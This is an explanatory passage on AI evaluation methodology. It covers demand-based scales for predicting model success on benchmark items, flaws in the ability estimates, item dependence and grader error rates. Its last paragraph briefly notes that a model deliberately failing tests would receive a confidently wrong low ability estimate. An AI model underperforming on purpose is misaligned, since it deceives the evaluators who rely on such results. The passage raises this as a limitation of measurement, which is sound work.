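Another way to judge a test is to check whether its results predict how a system will perform on tasks outside the test. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that an average score does not help predict success on individual items. If a model scores 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark, that average predicts the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

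Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues instead describe each item by what it demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and length, each running from 0 to "5 or above", with worked examples for every level. A language model then rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They ran 15 models on these items. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict whether the model would pass an item, using the item's ratings and a measure of how easy its answer is to guess.

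They compared this program with a language model they had trained to predict success from the question's text. One measure of prediction quality is AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the tested model passed than to a randomly chosen item it failed. Random guessing gives 0.5. The other measure is calibration error, the average difference between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate.

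| Items to predict | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, question text | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The demand ratings were better at ranking unfamiliar items but not familiar ones. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the decline to gaps in their data, because their 20 benchmarks lack some combinations of demands and have few extremely hard items. If they are right, better coverage of the demands would improve prediction, so coverage would matter even to someone who only wants to anticipate failures.

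The ratings also showed that some benchmarks do not measure what their designers intended. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also places considerable demands on several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty in such reasoning, so they cannot distinguish a fairly good model from an excellent one.

Unlike item difficulties estimated with item response theory, these ratings do not change when someone tests another model, but they do depend on the people who wrote the scales and the language model that applied them. The available items can also be too easy to measure the best models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which analyses 21 models, finds that the best have passed level 5 on every scale, but the collection has no items above that level. Ability estimates above level 5 are therefore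 extrapolated from items that the models find fairly easy.

The same analysis describes a flaw in how the method calculates abilities. Suppose a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a model has an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in science. The model will probably fail because its science ability is too low. But the method assigns each question to its highest demand, so the failure lowers the model's estimated ability in mathematics and leaves the estimate for science unchanged.

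### Errors that the formulas leave out

The standard formulas treat each recorded result as correct and independent of the others. *CalibratedRubric* lists dependence between items as a limitation of its method. If the items fall into groups of ten that a system always passes or fails together, the calculated standard error will be too small by a factor of √10, about 3.2.

Grading errors remove the largest share of information from items that already provide little, such as those a system almost always solves. Datacurve reported that SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. At these rates, if a system solves an item with probability P, the chance of a recorded pass is 0.76P + 0.085(1 − P), which rises more slowly with ability than P does. An item that the system solves half the time keeps 47% of its information, while one that it solves 98%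 of the time keeps only 5%, because nearly all the recorded failures are grader mistakes. Evaluators comparing two very strong systems may therefore gain more from checking the grader than from adding items.

These calculations also assume that a system tries equally hard on every item and behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that deliberately fails will receive a low ability estimate with a small standard error. Adding more items of the same kind would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.
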